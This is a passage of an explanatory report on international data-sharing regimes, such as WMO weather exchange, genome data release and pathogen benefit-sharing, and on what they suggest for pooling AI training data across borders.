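# International scientific data-sharing regimes and what they imply for AI training data

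## What are data-sharing regimes, and what would pooling AI training data mean?

A data-sharing regime is the set of rules, institutions and habits that determine who must supply data, who may use it and on what conditions. Countries have had one for weather observations since the mid-twentieth century. Others cover genome sequences, genetic material from nature, and the viruses that cause epidemics. AI systems also draw on data from many countries, but Aaronson (2024) points out in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* that governments have few binding international rules for data of any kind. About 90 World Trade Organization members reached a provisional text on electronic commerce in July 2024, but it contains no binding language on the free flow of data and does not mention AI.

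The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, uses the term "data access and sharing arrangements" for nearly the same thing. Its 2021 recommendation on data defines these as the legal, contractual and institutional frameworks that set the conditions of access. The definition of a data-sharing regime should also include customs, since some sharing began as a custom among scientists before anyone wrote it into a contract.

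Every regime has providers, who supply data or samples, and users, who make something from them. The same party can be both. A national weather service, for example, shares its own readings and uses everyone else's to make forecasts. A country that sends a virus sample to a foreign vaccine maker may be only a provider.

### Four existing regimes

National weather services exchange observations and the output of forecasting models through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency with 193 member states and territories. The WMO dates its main exchange system, the World Weather Watch, to 1961. Under WMO policy (WMO, 2021), members "shall" exchange core data freely and "should" exchange recommended data, but they may set conditions on how recommended data are used.

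Genome scientists deposit DNA sequences in public databases that anyone may search and copy. The operators of the main databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, have exchanged entries since the 1980s. In 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed to release new sequences within about a day.

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 UN treaty, states hold sovereign rights over the plants, animals and microbes on their territory and may ask for a share of what users gain from them. The parties have since extended this benefit-sharing to digital sequence information (DSI), their loosely defined term for genetic sequence data, and opened the Cali Fund in February 2025 to collect contributions from companies that use DSI.

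Laboratories around the world have sent influenza viruses to a World Health Organization (WHO) network since 1952. In 2011, governments tied that supply to benefits such as vaccines through the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. The WHO's assembly adopted a wider treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, but the treaty still lacks its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Governments aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

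The genetic-resource and pathogen regimes both rest on access and benefit-sharing. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes this principle as a bargain in which the provider grants access only on conditions both sides agree to beforehand, and the user returns a fair share of the benefits.

### What training data is, and when a model uses it

Training data is the text, images, measurements or sequences from which an AI model learns its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds. Developers use data at several stages, and a data provider gives up something different at each. Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) describe most of these stages in *From scraping to ethical sharing*, the first report of an initiative called VIADUCT. Staff and advisers of the French research institute Inria produced the report, and the OECD published it on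 its AI site, but it does not represent the views of OECD governments.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains the model on a very large, general body of data so that it learns the basics, such as grammar and vocabulary for a language model or the look of common objects for an image model. Much of this data comes from web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Common Crawl, an archive of scraped pages, held over 300 billion pages in early 2026, according to the OECD's *Rethinking AI data*, a summary by the VIADUCT team. Pre-training datasets have doubled in size roughly every six months since 2010.

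Fine-tuning comes after pre-training and uses much less data for a narrower purpose. A developer who wants a model to hold a conversation trains it further on pairs of instructions and good answers. For a medical assistant, the developer might use MedDialog, a collection of medical dialogues. A hospital or ministry can fine-tune a model that someone else pre-trained.

Testers keep evaluation data out of training and use it to measure what the finished model can do. If it leaks into the training data, the model may do well only because it has seen the answers, so testers have a reason to keep it closed even when they want everyone to benefit from the results.

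Constantin and colleagues also describe retrieval, in which a system looks up documents when it answers and adds them to the user's prompt without changing any parameters. A data provider can later cut off a retrieval service, but it cannot easily withdraw data already used in pre-training, because developers have no reliable way to make a model unlearn particular data.

Developers have meanwhile become more interested in data that scrapers cannot reach, such as engineering files, X-rays and financial records. Constantin and colleagues say such closed data makes up 95% of all digital content. That figure is loose because it comes from an encyclopaedia entry on the "deep web", meaning everything that search engines do not index, much of which would be useless for training. They argue more convincingly that specialist tasks, such as pathology, need specialist records, and that the organisations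 holding those records have seen little reason to share them.

### The legal kinds

For the European Union, Constantin and colleagues sort training data into five legal categories: copyrighted works, personal data, trade secrets, public-sector data and open data. The table follows their classification, with examples mostly from the OECD summary.

| Kind | Examples | Condition for training on it in the EU | Payment to the holder |
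|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted works | News articles, books, music, social media posts | Lawful access for scientific research; for other uses, also no opt-out by the holder | Whatever the parties agree |
| Personal data | Medical records, customer histories, phone locations | A legal ground, such as consent or legitimate interest, and a stated purpose | None, since personal data is not a tradeable commodity |
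| Trade secrets | Engineering blueprints, a drug company's molecule database | The holder's approval and strict confidentiality | Whatever the parties agree |
| Public-sector data | National statistics, texts of law, company registers | None in most cases, commercial use included | At most the cost of supplying it |
| Open data | Nineteenth-century books, Wikipedia, open-source code | Licence terms at most, such as crediting the author | At most the cost of supplying it |

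One file can fall into several rows. A newspaper profile is a copyrighted work that contains personal data, and a hospital's scans are personal data that the hospital may also treat as a commercial asset. The stricter rule then tends to determine what anyone can do with the file.

The types of data in the table also raise different problems when they are shared. A trade secret is protected only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that shares its molecule database without safeguards may lose its legal claim to the data. Copyright survives publication, but a publisher who opts out of AI training has trouble enforcing that choice, because there is no common technical standard for opting out and developers seldom disclose what they trained on. Governments must open public-sector data, but much of it remains unavailable in practice because small local bodies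 lack the money and skills to clean and publish it.

All of this is EU law. Japan, Singapore, Israel and the United States have much broader copyright exceptions for data analysis. In the 2025 case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court found that training on copyrighted books was fair use, though it did not excuse the company's pirated copies. A publisher's opt-out can therefore bind a commercial developer in Paris but not one in Tokyo. Anyone who pools data across borders has to write common terms or accept different terms in each country where someone trains a model.

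### Three forms of cross-border pool

A pool is data from several holders that users can work with as one collection under common terms, whether or not anyone copies it to one place. Common Crawl also lets users work with many holders' data as one collection, but it lacks common terms because it scrapes web pages without the agreement of the people who wrote them.

Suppose three hospitals, in Kenya, Norway and Brazil, each hold 1,000 chest scans and want a model that detects tuberculosis. They could pool the scans in three ways.

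The simplest arrangement is open release. Each hospital removes anything that could identify a patient and publishes its scans, which anyone in the world may then copy for any purpose. Under the OECD's definition of open data, the publisher may ask users only to credit the source, preserve the record of where the data came from (its provenance) and keep the data intact and open. Once the scans are published, the hospitals have no practical way to recall them.

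With controlled access, the hospitals release the scans only to approved users who have agreed to conditions, such as using the scans for tuberculosis research and not trying to identify patients. Users might have to work inside a secure computing facility. Somebody has to vet applicants and notice when users break the terms. *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data*, a 2025 OECD policy paper, also describes a middle position between controlled and open access, where the holder may charge a fee but must offer everyone the same terms.

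The hospitals could also train jointly without transferring any scans, a method called federated training. It works in rounds:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans, on its own computers.
3. Each sends back the resulting changes to the parameters, and no scans.
4. The coordinator combines the changes, usually by averaging them, and sends out the merged model for another round.

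Secure multi-party computation, an added layer of encryption, lets the coordinator see the combined update without seeing any one hospital's contribution. It requires computing power and technical staff at every site, which the poorest partner may not have.

In federated training, a model still leaves the hospital, and models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data. For this reason, the OECD regards certain AI models as a complex form of data and recommends governing them by the same principles as other data. If that is right, three hospitals that have kept every scan on site still need to agree on who may have the model.

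### Non-rivalry and excludability

Using data doesn't leave less of it for others, unlike burning oil, to which data is usually compared. If the Norwegian hospital trains a model on the Kenyan scans, the Kenyan hospital still has all 1,000. Economists call such a good non-rival. If the three hospitals pool their scans, each can train on 3,000 instead of 1,000 without giving up the use of its own.

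Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a model of an economy around this property. They conclude that society may gain from using data broadly, even after allowing for people's wish for privacy. They give the example of a diagnostic algorithm for medical scans, which will be worse if it is trained on one hospital's patients than on every patient in the country.

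Separately, a good is excludable if its holder can keep out those who do not pay or do not accept the terms. The Kenyan hospital's scans are excludable while they sit on its own server, but not after an open release, when a fourth hospital that contributed nothing can train on all 3,000. Excludability therefore depends on what the holder has done with the scans and how well it can police copies. Economists call a good that is non-rival and non-excludable a public good. The standard worry about public goods is that too few people will pay to produce them when they can wait for someone else to do it. This worry applies to scans because they cost money to take, label and store, even though copying them is almost free.

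Data holders who can exclude others may share too little. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm stops selling data to other firms when the profit from another sale no longer outweighs the added risk that a competitor will drive it out of business. Going out of business would hurt the firm's owners much more than society, because a new firm would take over its place and knowledge. Firms therefore hoard data that society would benefit from sharing. A carmaker such as Tesla keeps its driving data from rivals such as Waymo, so both companies' cars are less safe than they could be.

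Their remedy is to give consumers ownership of the data about them, so that each person can sell it to several firms. In most of their simulations, this comes close to the best possible outcome. It would conflict with the position of European data protection authorities, reported by Constantin and colleagues, that personal data cannot be a tradeable commodity.

A critique from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research centre, disputes the premise that other firms would want the data. When the casino company Caesars Entertainment went through bankruptcy, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, more than any of its other assets. Yet the programme looked hard to sell, because buyers would have struggled to combine it with their own loyalty programmes. Data is non-rival, meaning that many users can use it at once, but they won't necessarily all find it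 useful. Chest scans taken on different machines with different labels could also prove less useful than hoped.

The equipment that delivers the data is still rivalrous. Bots made up over 30% of web traffic in 2025, and some sites block AI scrapers partly because the visits overload their servers. A free archive can therefore run short of bandwidth or staff even though downloads don't use up its data.

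### The question

A data pool can fail if providers withhold anything worth having, or if users take the data and ignore the terms. The Cali Fund illustrates the second problem. Companies can already download genetic sequence data from public databases. The president of the Convention on Biological Diversity's conference reaffirmed the suggested contribution to the fund, 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue, in an October 2026 draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. But Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), an account of the same conference, describes the fund as nearly empty two years after governments agreed to it.

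People disagree about how AI training data should be shared. Advocates of open release worry most that data will stay inaccessible. Those who want providers to have payment or control worry that a few rich companies will take everything and return little. Others would restrict some data whatever the terms, for security or privacy reasons. Older data-sharing regimes have tried versions of all three approaches, some for decades. Much of the disagreement is therefore a question of evidence about which terms attracted data and compliance in the past, and whether they would do so for AI.

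## How did countries agree to exchange weather data for free?

In numerical weather prediction, a computer model starts with an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere and uses the laws of physics to calculate what will happen next. Riishojgaard, Zillman and colleagues explain in *WMO Data Exchange* (2021) that a country with only its own readings can predict its weather for a few hours, or perhaps a day. To forecast more than a few days ahead, it needs readings from the rest of the globe.

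WMO (2021), in a list of answers for its members, compares the starting estimate for a forecast to a jigsaw puzzle of 1,000 pieces, of which the United States might hold 100, Russia 200, South Africa 50 and Singapore one or two. Nobody can see the picture until all the pieces are in one place. It adds that a reading that never leaves the station is no use to any forecast, which is about right for next week's weather but slightly overstated for this afternoon's, because a local reading still helps there.

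Forecasts made in hindsight give some evidence of how much the extra readings matter. Riishojgaard and colleagues compared such forecasts for every year since 1950, all made with the same modern system, so changes in accuracy come mostly from changes in the observations. Forecasts for Australia and New Zealand improved sharply around 1979, when an international experiment added satellites and other instruments. Forecasts for Europe, where coverage was already good, changed much less.

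### World Weather Watch

Meteorologists exchanged weather readings across borders in the nineteenth century, and in 1873 they founded a non-governmental body to coordinate the exchange. After the Second World War, governments replaced that body with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and made data exchange one of its central purposes.

The World Weather Watch made the exchange a daily routine. The WMO dates it to 1961, but Rasmussen writes in *International Cooperation in Meteorology* that the WMO's congress did not approve the concept until April 1963. The system started work in 1967. Countries run observing stations, a telecommunications network carries the readings, and a few centres with large computers turn them into analyses and forecasts, which go back to every member. A small weather service that could never afford a supercomputer therefore gets a global forecast in return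 for readings from a few stations.

The United States began running global computer forecasts on 18 September 1974, using the exchanged readings and data from its own satellites. In August 1979, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments had set up to pool their computing and expertise, became the second centre to do so. ECMWF later became a main party to the argument over whether weather data should be free.

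### The dispute of the 1990s

In the 1980s, governments in several countries, most of them in Western Europe, began telling their weather services to earn part of their own costs, so data that the services had given away became something to sell. *From Licensing to Open Access* (2026), by Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues at ECMWF, describes how ECMWF started licensing its forecasts at its member states' request. The price depended on the number of variables, the size of the area and the level of detail, and customers could not pass the data on. Member states wanted the income, and each national service wanted to remain the main distributor in its own country.

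By contrast, US federal policy called for agencies to release all public information without restrictions, at no more than the cost of sending it out, as Weiss explains from inside the US National Weather Service in *Borders in Cyberspace*. Businesses in Europe could thus build products on American data for almost nothing, while American businesses could not get ECMWF forecasts in real time. ECMWF generally refused individual US researchers as well, according to the National Research Council's *Capacity of U.S. Climate Modeling to Support Climate Change Assessment Activities* (1998).

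The same volume reprints a memo by Elbert Friday, who represented the United States at the WMO. Friday recalls Julian Hunt, the head of the British Met Office, saying he would not publish his climate projections because they were too commercially valuable to give away. Friday was on the other side of the argument, so Hunt may have put it differently.

The fullest account of the negotiations is also by a participant, John Zillman, an Australian who was the WMO's first vice-president at the time. Zillman (2019), in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40*, says that by the early 1990s the WMO was close to a "data war". Its executive council tried to distinguish "basic" from "special" meteorological services, but split between members who wanted to keep free exchange and members who wanted to sell data or saw no way to prevent its sale. When the WMO's congress opened on 30 May 1995,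 a subgroup took over the problem and worked late into the night for weeks.

It produced a single draft just as time was running out. On 21 June the president put the draft to the full congress. Nobody objected, and the delegates stood and applauded. Zillman admits that they did not really understand everything they had adopted.

### Resolution 40

The text they adopted, WMO's *Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)*, divides weather data into two categories. Members "shall" provide the first, essential data, without charge and with no conditions on use. An annex lists the essential data, including surface readings every six hours from the basic regional networks, all available reports from ships, buoys, aircraft and weather balloons, and severe weather warnings. Together, these data were meant to be enough to describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 km.

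Members "should" also provide additional data, but they may restrict its re-export for commercial purposes. France, for example, could send Kenya extra readings and forbid a company in Nairobi from selling them in Germany. Researchers and teachers are to get both essential and additional data free for non-commercial work. If a country ignores the conditions, the service that supplied the additional data can stop sending it. The resolution contains no such penalty for essential data.

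The drafters also had to decide whether restrictions on data should extend to products made from it. If a user can easily recover the original data from a product, the product carries the same restrictions. Output from global forecasting models carries none, even if the input data was restricted. People now argue about whether restrictions on training data should extend to AI models.

The Americans secured free exchange of the data that global forecasts depend on, and the Europeans could keep selling the rest. Tensions continued after the agreement. Eight months later, in February 1996, the Times Higher Education's *Data wars dispute hits research* (1996) reported an American threat to limit how much US weather data scientists in Europe could get. The threat extended to readings from American polar satellites, then the only ones measuring temperature and moisture around the whole globe.

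European sales also continued. In October 1999 the European Commission approved Ecomet, a group through which national weather services sold their products jointly, according to UIA's encyclopaedia entry *Providing meteorological data*. ECMWF took in about €135 million from data licences between 2008 and 2025. Resolution 40 stopped the commercial dispute from spreading to the minimum data that every forecaster needs, but it did not make weather data free in general.

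### Resolution 1

By 2021 the settlement had become awkward to run because it covered only weather data exchanged between national weather services, while water and climate data had separate, weaker resolutions. *WMO Data Policy for the 21st Century* (Adrian, Jean and colleagues, 2021) also points to the rise of private and academic data holders, and to European Union law that was pushing public bodies towards open data. In October 2021 the WMO's congress replaced the older resolutions with Resolution 1, which covers weather, climate, water, oceans, ice, the composition of the atmosphere and space weather.

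The WMO's 2021 data policy keeps two tiers but renames them core and recommended data. It also tightens the definition of "free and unrestricted", which in 1995 meant without charge and without discrimination. The term now means that anyone may use, reuse and share the data without charge or conditions, though a request for credit does not count as a condition. The output of the main global forecasting models is core data, so countries that send readings have a written promise of forecasts in return.

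Providers of recommended data can now set conditions that do not concern commercial re-export. They should still give the data free to public research and education for non-commercial work.

The resolution names broad categories of data and leaves the details, such as which stations must report and how often, to the WMO's technical regulations. Congress must also approve changes to those regulations, but it can add a type of measurement without renegotiating the whole agreement, which nobody was eager to do after 1995. But the resolution alone therefore obliges members to do very little. In its answers to members, the WMO says that the policy in principle creates no new duty to exchange data and that there is no deadline for carrying it out.

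The resolution also recognises governments' right to choose how, and how much, they share, once they have "done their utmost" to carry out the congress's decisions. A government that wants to withhold data can cite that clause, which also includes a warning that international exchange will not last without reciprocity.

Private companies are harder to bring in because the WMO's members are states and territories, so the resolution works through governments that buy from companies. If a government buys core data, it should obtain a licence that allows free international exchange. For other purchases, the resolution encourages the government to ask whether other countries need the data and might share the cost. It asks companies that benefit from open public data only to consider sharing some of their own, where this makes economic sense. University researchers supply much of the data on oceans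 and ice. The resolution offers them free access to government data, as well as credit when weather services use theirs.

### Paying countries to observe

A duty to share weather data is of little use if a country has no working stations. The core data comes first of all from the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON), which WMO members agreed in 2019 to design. Regions used to decide what to observe, but GBON sets a global minimum. On land, countries must have a surface station at least every 200 km and a weather-balloon station at least every 500 km. Under WMO rules, surface stations share their readings every hour and balloon stations every 12 hours. Balloon stations are more expensive to run because each launch normally uses up a balloon and a set of instruments.

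Many countries cannot afford this, so the WMO and two other UN bodies created the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), which began work in July 2022. In Rwanda, for example, Finland's weather service advised the Rwandan weather service on which stations were missing or below standard, and the UN Development Programme managed the spending on improvements. Engineers upgraded the surface stations and connected them to the international network, and the number of stations that met the GBON standard rose from one to four.

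By April 2026 the fund had approved $126 million for equipment and training in 23 countries, about half of it for Africa, according to SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). Another 38 countries were at the planning stage or had finished it. More than 100 countries have asked for help, and the fund says it needs another $150 million by 2027. In February 2025 it postponed requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia because it was short of money, and approved them a year later.

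Practical problems cause much of the remaining delay. Crews in Solomon Islands had to clear unexploded Second World War munitions from building sites. In Mozambique, a planned site turned out to be in the shadow of a 15-metre building.

### Who complies

The figures for poor and remote countries are bad. The table combines SOFF's figures with the Global Climate Observing System's count of monthly climate reports from 40 Pacific stations (GCOS, 2026).

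| Countries | What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries and small island states | Required surface stations reporting to the GBON standard | 9% | SOFF |
| Least developed countries and small island states | Required balloon stations reporting to the GBON standard | 13% | SOFF |
| Pacific islands | Surface stations meeting the GBON standard | About 10% | SOFF |
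| 39 fragile and conflict-affected states | Surface stations reporting | 7 stations in all | SOFF |
| 17 Pacific countries and territories | Monthly climate reports received, April 2025 to March 2026 | 246 of 480 (51%) | GCOS |

SOFF's percentages come from a WMO baseline assessment, so they may leave out stations that have started reporting since. The GCOS figure is more recent but is based on an easier requirement, since a station that fails to report every hour can still send a monthly summary.

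A group of development banks and UN agencies reported in 2021 that weather-balloon observations in Africa had fallen by as much as half between 2015 and 2020. That year, Riishojgaard and colleagues described a wider decline, in which coverage had shrunk over two decades in many developing countries. They added that the few balloon readings from the tropics improve forecasts far more than their number would suggest.

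Since then Africa has received money, but getting balloons into use has been slow. At the end of 2025, three balloon stations in Tanzania were nearly complete, and buying and installing balloon equipment was one of the fund's main causes of delay. It is too early to say that Africa has recovered what it lost.

### Enforcement without sanctions

Resolution 1 sets no penalty for a country that withholds core data. The WMO relies first on making failures visible. Its monitoring system tracks and maps which stations' readings reach the global forecasting centres. The resolution also requires the WMO's secretary-general to report on how members carry it out. Publicity may embarrass a government that could report and doesn't, but it can't do much to help one that lacks the supplies to take readings, such as weather balloons.

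Reciprocity gives countries less reason to share data than it seems to, because a country that sends nothing still receives the global forecasts, which are core data. The other members could try to cut it off, but that would gain them no readings and would leave its people with worse storm warnings.

The country does lose accuracy at home, because the model starts from a poorer guess about the weather there. In experiments that ECMWF ran for SOFF, extra surface and balloon observations reduced forecast errors by over 30% in Africa and by at most 20% in the Pacific islands. SOFF uses these results to raise money, so it has an interest in the larger numbers. The results are a good reason for African governments to make observations, but a less certain reason for European donors to fund them, because the gains were in the regions that got the new observations. SOFF's steering committee has since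 endorsed more experiments on forecasts one to five days ahead, by which time the weather has had longer to travel.

Funding is therefore the strongest tool for getting countries to comply. Most of the shortfall in the table is in countries that would gain from complying but can't afford to, and a fine would only make them poorer.

### Strains since 2021

Some of the gaps are now in rich countries. For much of 2026, weather offices across large parts of the central and western United States missed the morning balloon launch that WMO standards require. Gerard (2026), in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*, blames staff shortages and poor maintenance, and reports that normal morning launches had resumed by early November. The WMO has also cut staff, according to Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*. European research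 funders held a workshop on what JPI Climate (2026) called "escalating threats" to the global climate observing system. The 1995 agreement kept a minimum of data free while letting governments sell the rest, but it offered no remedy for governments that stop collecting data.

Commercial observations raise a different problem. Companies now fly small satellites that measure how the atmosphere bends navigation signals, which reveals its temperature and moisture. Until recently, such readings came from large government satellites, and the data was shared under Resolution 40. SpaceNews found academic and government researchers deeply concerned that they would lose access as companies took over. A government can buy a licence that covers the whole world, as Resolution 1 recommends for core data, but then it pays for everyone. If it buys a cheaper licence for its own use, it can't share the kind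 of data that used to be free.

States also interpret their duties differently. In 2021 WMO called members' application of its data policy "highly inconsistent" and described a gradual erosion of exchange, which it blamed on outdated rules. WMO is still completing those rules, and in November 2026 its infrastructure commission approved technical regulations for the internet-based system that is replacing the old telecommunications network (WMO, 2026). A common format will make sharing easier but won't persuade a country that has decided against it.

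### ECMWF opens its data

ECMWF, the best-known seller of weather data, gave up charging for it. Its council decided in December 2019 to move gradually to open data, under pressure from EU law and from member states that wanted the change. In October 2025 ECMWF put its whole catalogue of operational forecasts under a licence that lets anyone reuse and resell them if they credit the source.

ECMWF's old licence was tedious to enforce. It banned customers from passing on the data but let them sell products from which nobody could extract the original data. Some customers made trivial changes to the data to get round the ban, and ECMWF found out mostly because competitors reported one another. Google has since adopted nearly the same distinction between data and products in its terms for real-time AI forecasts.

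ECMWF produces over 400 terabytes of data a day, far more than it could deliver to the whole world, so it offers only a selection for free. This selection was at first less detailed than its full forecasts, and ECMWF charges for guaranteed delivery, round-the-clock support and larger volumes. It released the data gradually, deciding each year how much licence income it could afford to lose, releasing data to match, and waiting to see which customers left. It lost less income than forecast every year and finished the process a year early.

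Of more than 480 paying organisations, fewer than 25 left in the first six months. Many used their savings to buy better service. Monthly downloads from ECMWF's own servers rose from about 980 to 1,300 terabytes, and cloud companies distributed even more. Weather services in poorer countries have also gained, because a dataset that ECMWF developed through SOFF is now free to all WMO members, according to ECMWF's *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* (2026).

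This is encouraging, but Pidduck and colleagues interpret it cautiously. Six months is a short time, and some customers may not have reached the end of their contracts. They count customers, not revenue, so they cannot rule out that many moved to cheaper agreements. They also don't know what the free service costs to run.

### The fear of losing income

Weather services that resist open data have legitimate financial concerns. They pay for the stations and computers, while private forecasters sell products made with the results. If the services stop charging for data, the finance ministry may not replace the lost income. ECMWF put all its licence revenue back into its operating budget. Its 35 member and co-operating states now support a service that people use worldwide, often in countries that contribute nothing. Even governments that favoured open data were reluctant to promise larger contributions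 before they knew the cost.

The WMO replies that data does the most good when the most people use it, and that many economic studies have found this. Pidduck and colleagues cite the US Landsat archive of satellite images, where daily downloads rose more than a hundredfold after the government stopped charging in 2008. Researchers put the yearly economic benefit at around a hundred times the lost revenue or more. ECMWF also depends on observations that other countries give it for free, so the states that fund it get something in return.

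This argument is stronger for a government than for the head of a weather service, because the gains go to farmers, insurers and everyone who gets a better forecast, while one agency loses money. Unless the government makes up the loss, the agency may have to close stations, leaving less data to share. Denmark addressed this by paying for the release of its weather data out of a public programme for economic growth.

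ECMWF managed without extra public money because customers such as energy companies and commodity traders will pay to get forecasts on time and have few other sources. A weather service in a small, poor country probably has far fewer such customers. Even ECMWF may not be able to rely on this income for long. It now gives away forecasts from an AI model trained on weather archives. These forecasts are ready earlier in the day than its conventional ones, and anyone with the starting data and a suitable computer can run the model themselves. Pidduck and colleagues have not yet seen this reduce sales much, but they expect that it could.

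## How did genome scientists come to release data at once, and where did they stop?

Governments took decades to negotiate the exchange of weather data, but scientists and their funders agreed on the Human Genome Project's data-release rule at a meeting in a Bermuda hotel in February 1996. The rule, known as the Bermuda Principles, was to release data within 24 hours.

Biologists normally released data when they published an article about it, which could be years after they collected it. In 1992, the Human Genome Project's American funders set a faster rule, which gave laboratories six months. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the later one-day rule to biologists who studied a nematode worm. They had shared unfinished results since the 1970s, because they were mapping the same animal together and needed to catch errors and coordinate the work. Two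 of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, later took up human sequencing and argued for the same practice there.

The principles also had a political purpose. Many scientists feared that patents on genes would block research, and a sequence that is already public is harder to patent.

### Why funders could insist

Some of the project's leading scientists and administrators had doubts about releasing data so quickly. It might spread errors, and it went against the custom of publishing first. It also clashed with policies in the United States, Germany, France and Japan that encouraged publicly funded researchers to patent and sell what they found.

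Laboratories accepted daily release mostly because of funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, so other countries had to accept daily release to stay in the project. Williams (2012) reports in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* that a laboratory that held data back could expect this to count against its next grant application. The World Meteorological Organization has no comparable leverage over a weather service that stops reporting.

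Compliance was looser than the 24-hour rule suggests. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the principles as aspirational and flexible in practice, and Germany, Japan and France needed exceptions from their own data policies to take part. The funders also had no power over scientists they did not fund.

### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his new company, Celera, announced that they would sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project, which had been aiming for 2005, moved its deadline to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft before then.

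Daily release put the public project at a disadvantage in this race. Celera downloaded the public data and combined it with its own, while the public laboratories got no data from Celera in return but still kept to daily release. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project continued until April 2003.

For those two years, Celera controlled some genes that the public project had not yet reached. Its terms were fairly mild. Anyone could view the data or order a free DVD, and academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass the data on. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew all of it would be free by 2003, but they paid because,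 Venter said, "they didn't want to wait for it."

In a 2013 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, the economist Williams used this episode to measure how much such restrictions held back later research. She compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with 2,851 genes that became public that year, and counted what scientists had done with each gene by 2009.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Estimated loss with the fullest controls, relative to the average gene |
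|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 28% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22% |

The raw gaps overstate the harm. Some public laboratories had first sequenced genes already known to matter medically, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. The last column adjusts for this using the number of papers published on each gene before 2001 and the gene's position in the genome. Williams summarizes the loss as 20 to 30 percent, which is a fair rounding for trait links and diagnostic tests but slightly high for papers.

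She ran two further tests to avoid comparing Celera's genes with more promising ones. In the first, she followed individual genes over time and found that the number of papers on a gene rose in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. In the second, she compared Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with those it reached in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so the timing was close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of papers per year, but years later the genes released in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits. Her results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research for one extra year of restriction and never making it up.

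These terms did a lot of damage for how mild they were. A company with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera, which developed tests of its own, to get a licence. One academic told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution let her share the data with her own graduate students. Free access for researchers, which weather services also offer for the data they restrict, may therefore be less useful than it appears.

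The study can't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers thought the competition sped up the public project, and an earlier genome could easily be worth more than the research lost on 6% of genes. Some of that research may also have moved to other genes. Williams concludes only that, once Celera had done the sequencing, it might have been better to pay the company a lump sum and make the data public at once.

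### Credit for those who release early

Daily release meant that a rival could download a genome and publish an analysis of it before the laboratory that had sequenced it. This was a problem for the laboratories because scientists earn jobs and grants by publishing. Between 1998 and 2003 the project's leaders revised the rules several times to deal with this problem.

In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought together funders, sequencers and database managers in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. They reaffirmed the rapid release of data and extended it to other "community resource projects", meaning projects whose main purpose is to produce data for everyone. In return, they asked users to cite the source and let the producers publish the first overall analysis. They also asked producers to publish a short description of the project and their plans early, so that users would know which analysis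 to leave to them.

The Fort Lauderdale agreement left it unclear how long everyone else should wait. A 2009 meeting in Toronto recommended early release for large datasets outside genomics too, such as surveys of proteins, and asked producers to say which analyses they were reserving and for how long, typically up to a year.

Neither agreement was a contract. Both relied on courtesy, and on journal editors and reviewers who might object to a paper that used the data before the scientists who produced it had published their own analysis. This could work among scientists who would meet again at conferences and review each other's grants, but a company that never publishes has much less to lose by ignoring the agreements.

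### Finding one person in a crowd

By the mid-2000s researchers were comparing the DNA of thousands of patients with that of healthy people to find variants linked to disease. They kept individual records private but often published pooled statistics, such as how common each variant was among the patients. It seemed safe to assume that nobody could identify an individual from these statistics.

Nils Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that this was wrong. Their method needs a DNA profile of the person in question, the published frequencies for the study group, and frequencies for a similar general population. For each variant it calculates

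D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's own value (0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether they carry no copies, one or two), P is the frequency in the general population and M is the frequency in the study group. Suppose someone carries two copies of a variant whose frequency is 40% in the population and 42% in the study. Then D is 0.60 − 0.58, or 0.02, so the person looks very slightly more like the study group. One variant proves nothing. But if the average of D over many thousands of variants is clearly above zero, the person was probably in the study. The method could detect someone who contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

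An attacker who already has someone's DNA profile could thus learn that the person had joined, for example, a study of people with schizophrenia. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust quickly removed such pooled statistics from the open web. But the need for a DNA profile limits the danger, and in 2018 the NIH made most of these statistics public again. Statistics from studies of groups that exposure might harm more could stay restricted.

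### Data access committees

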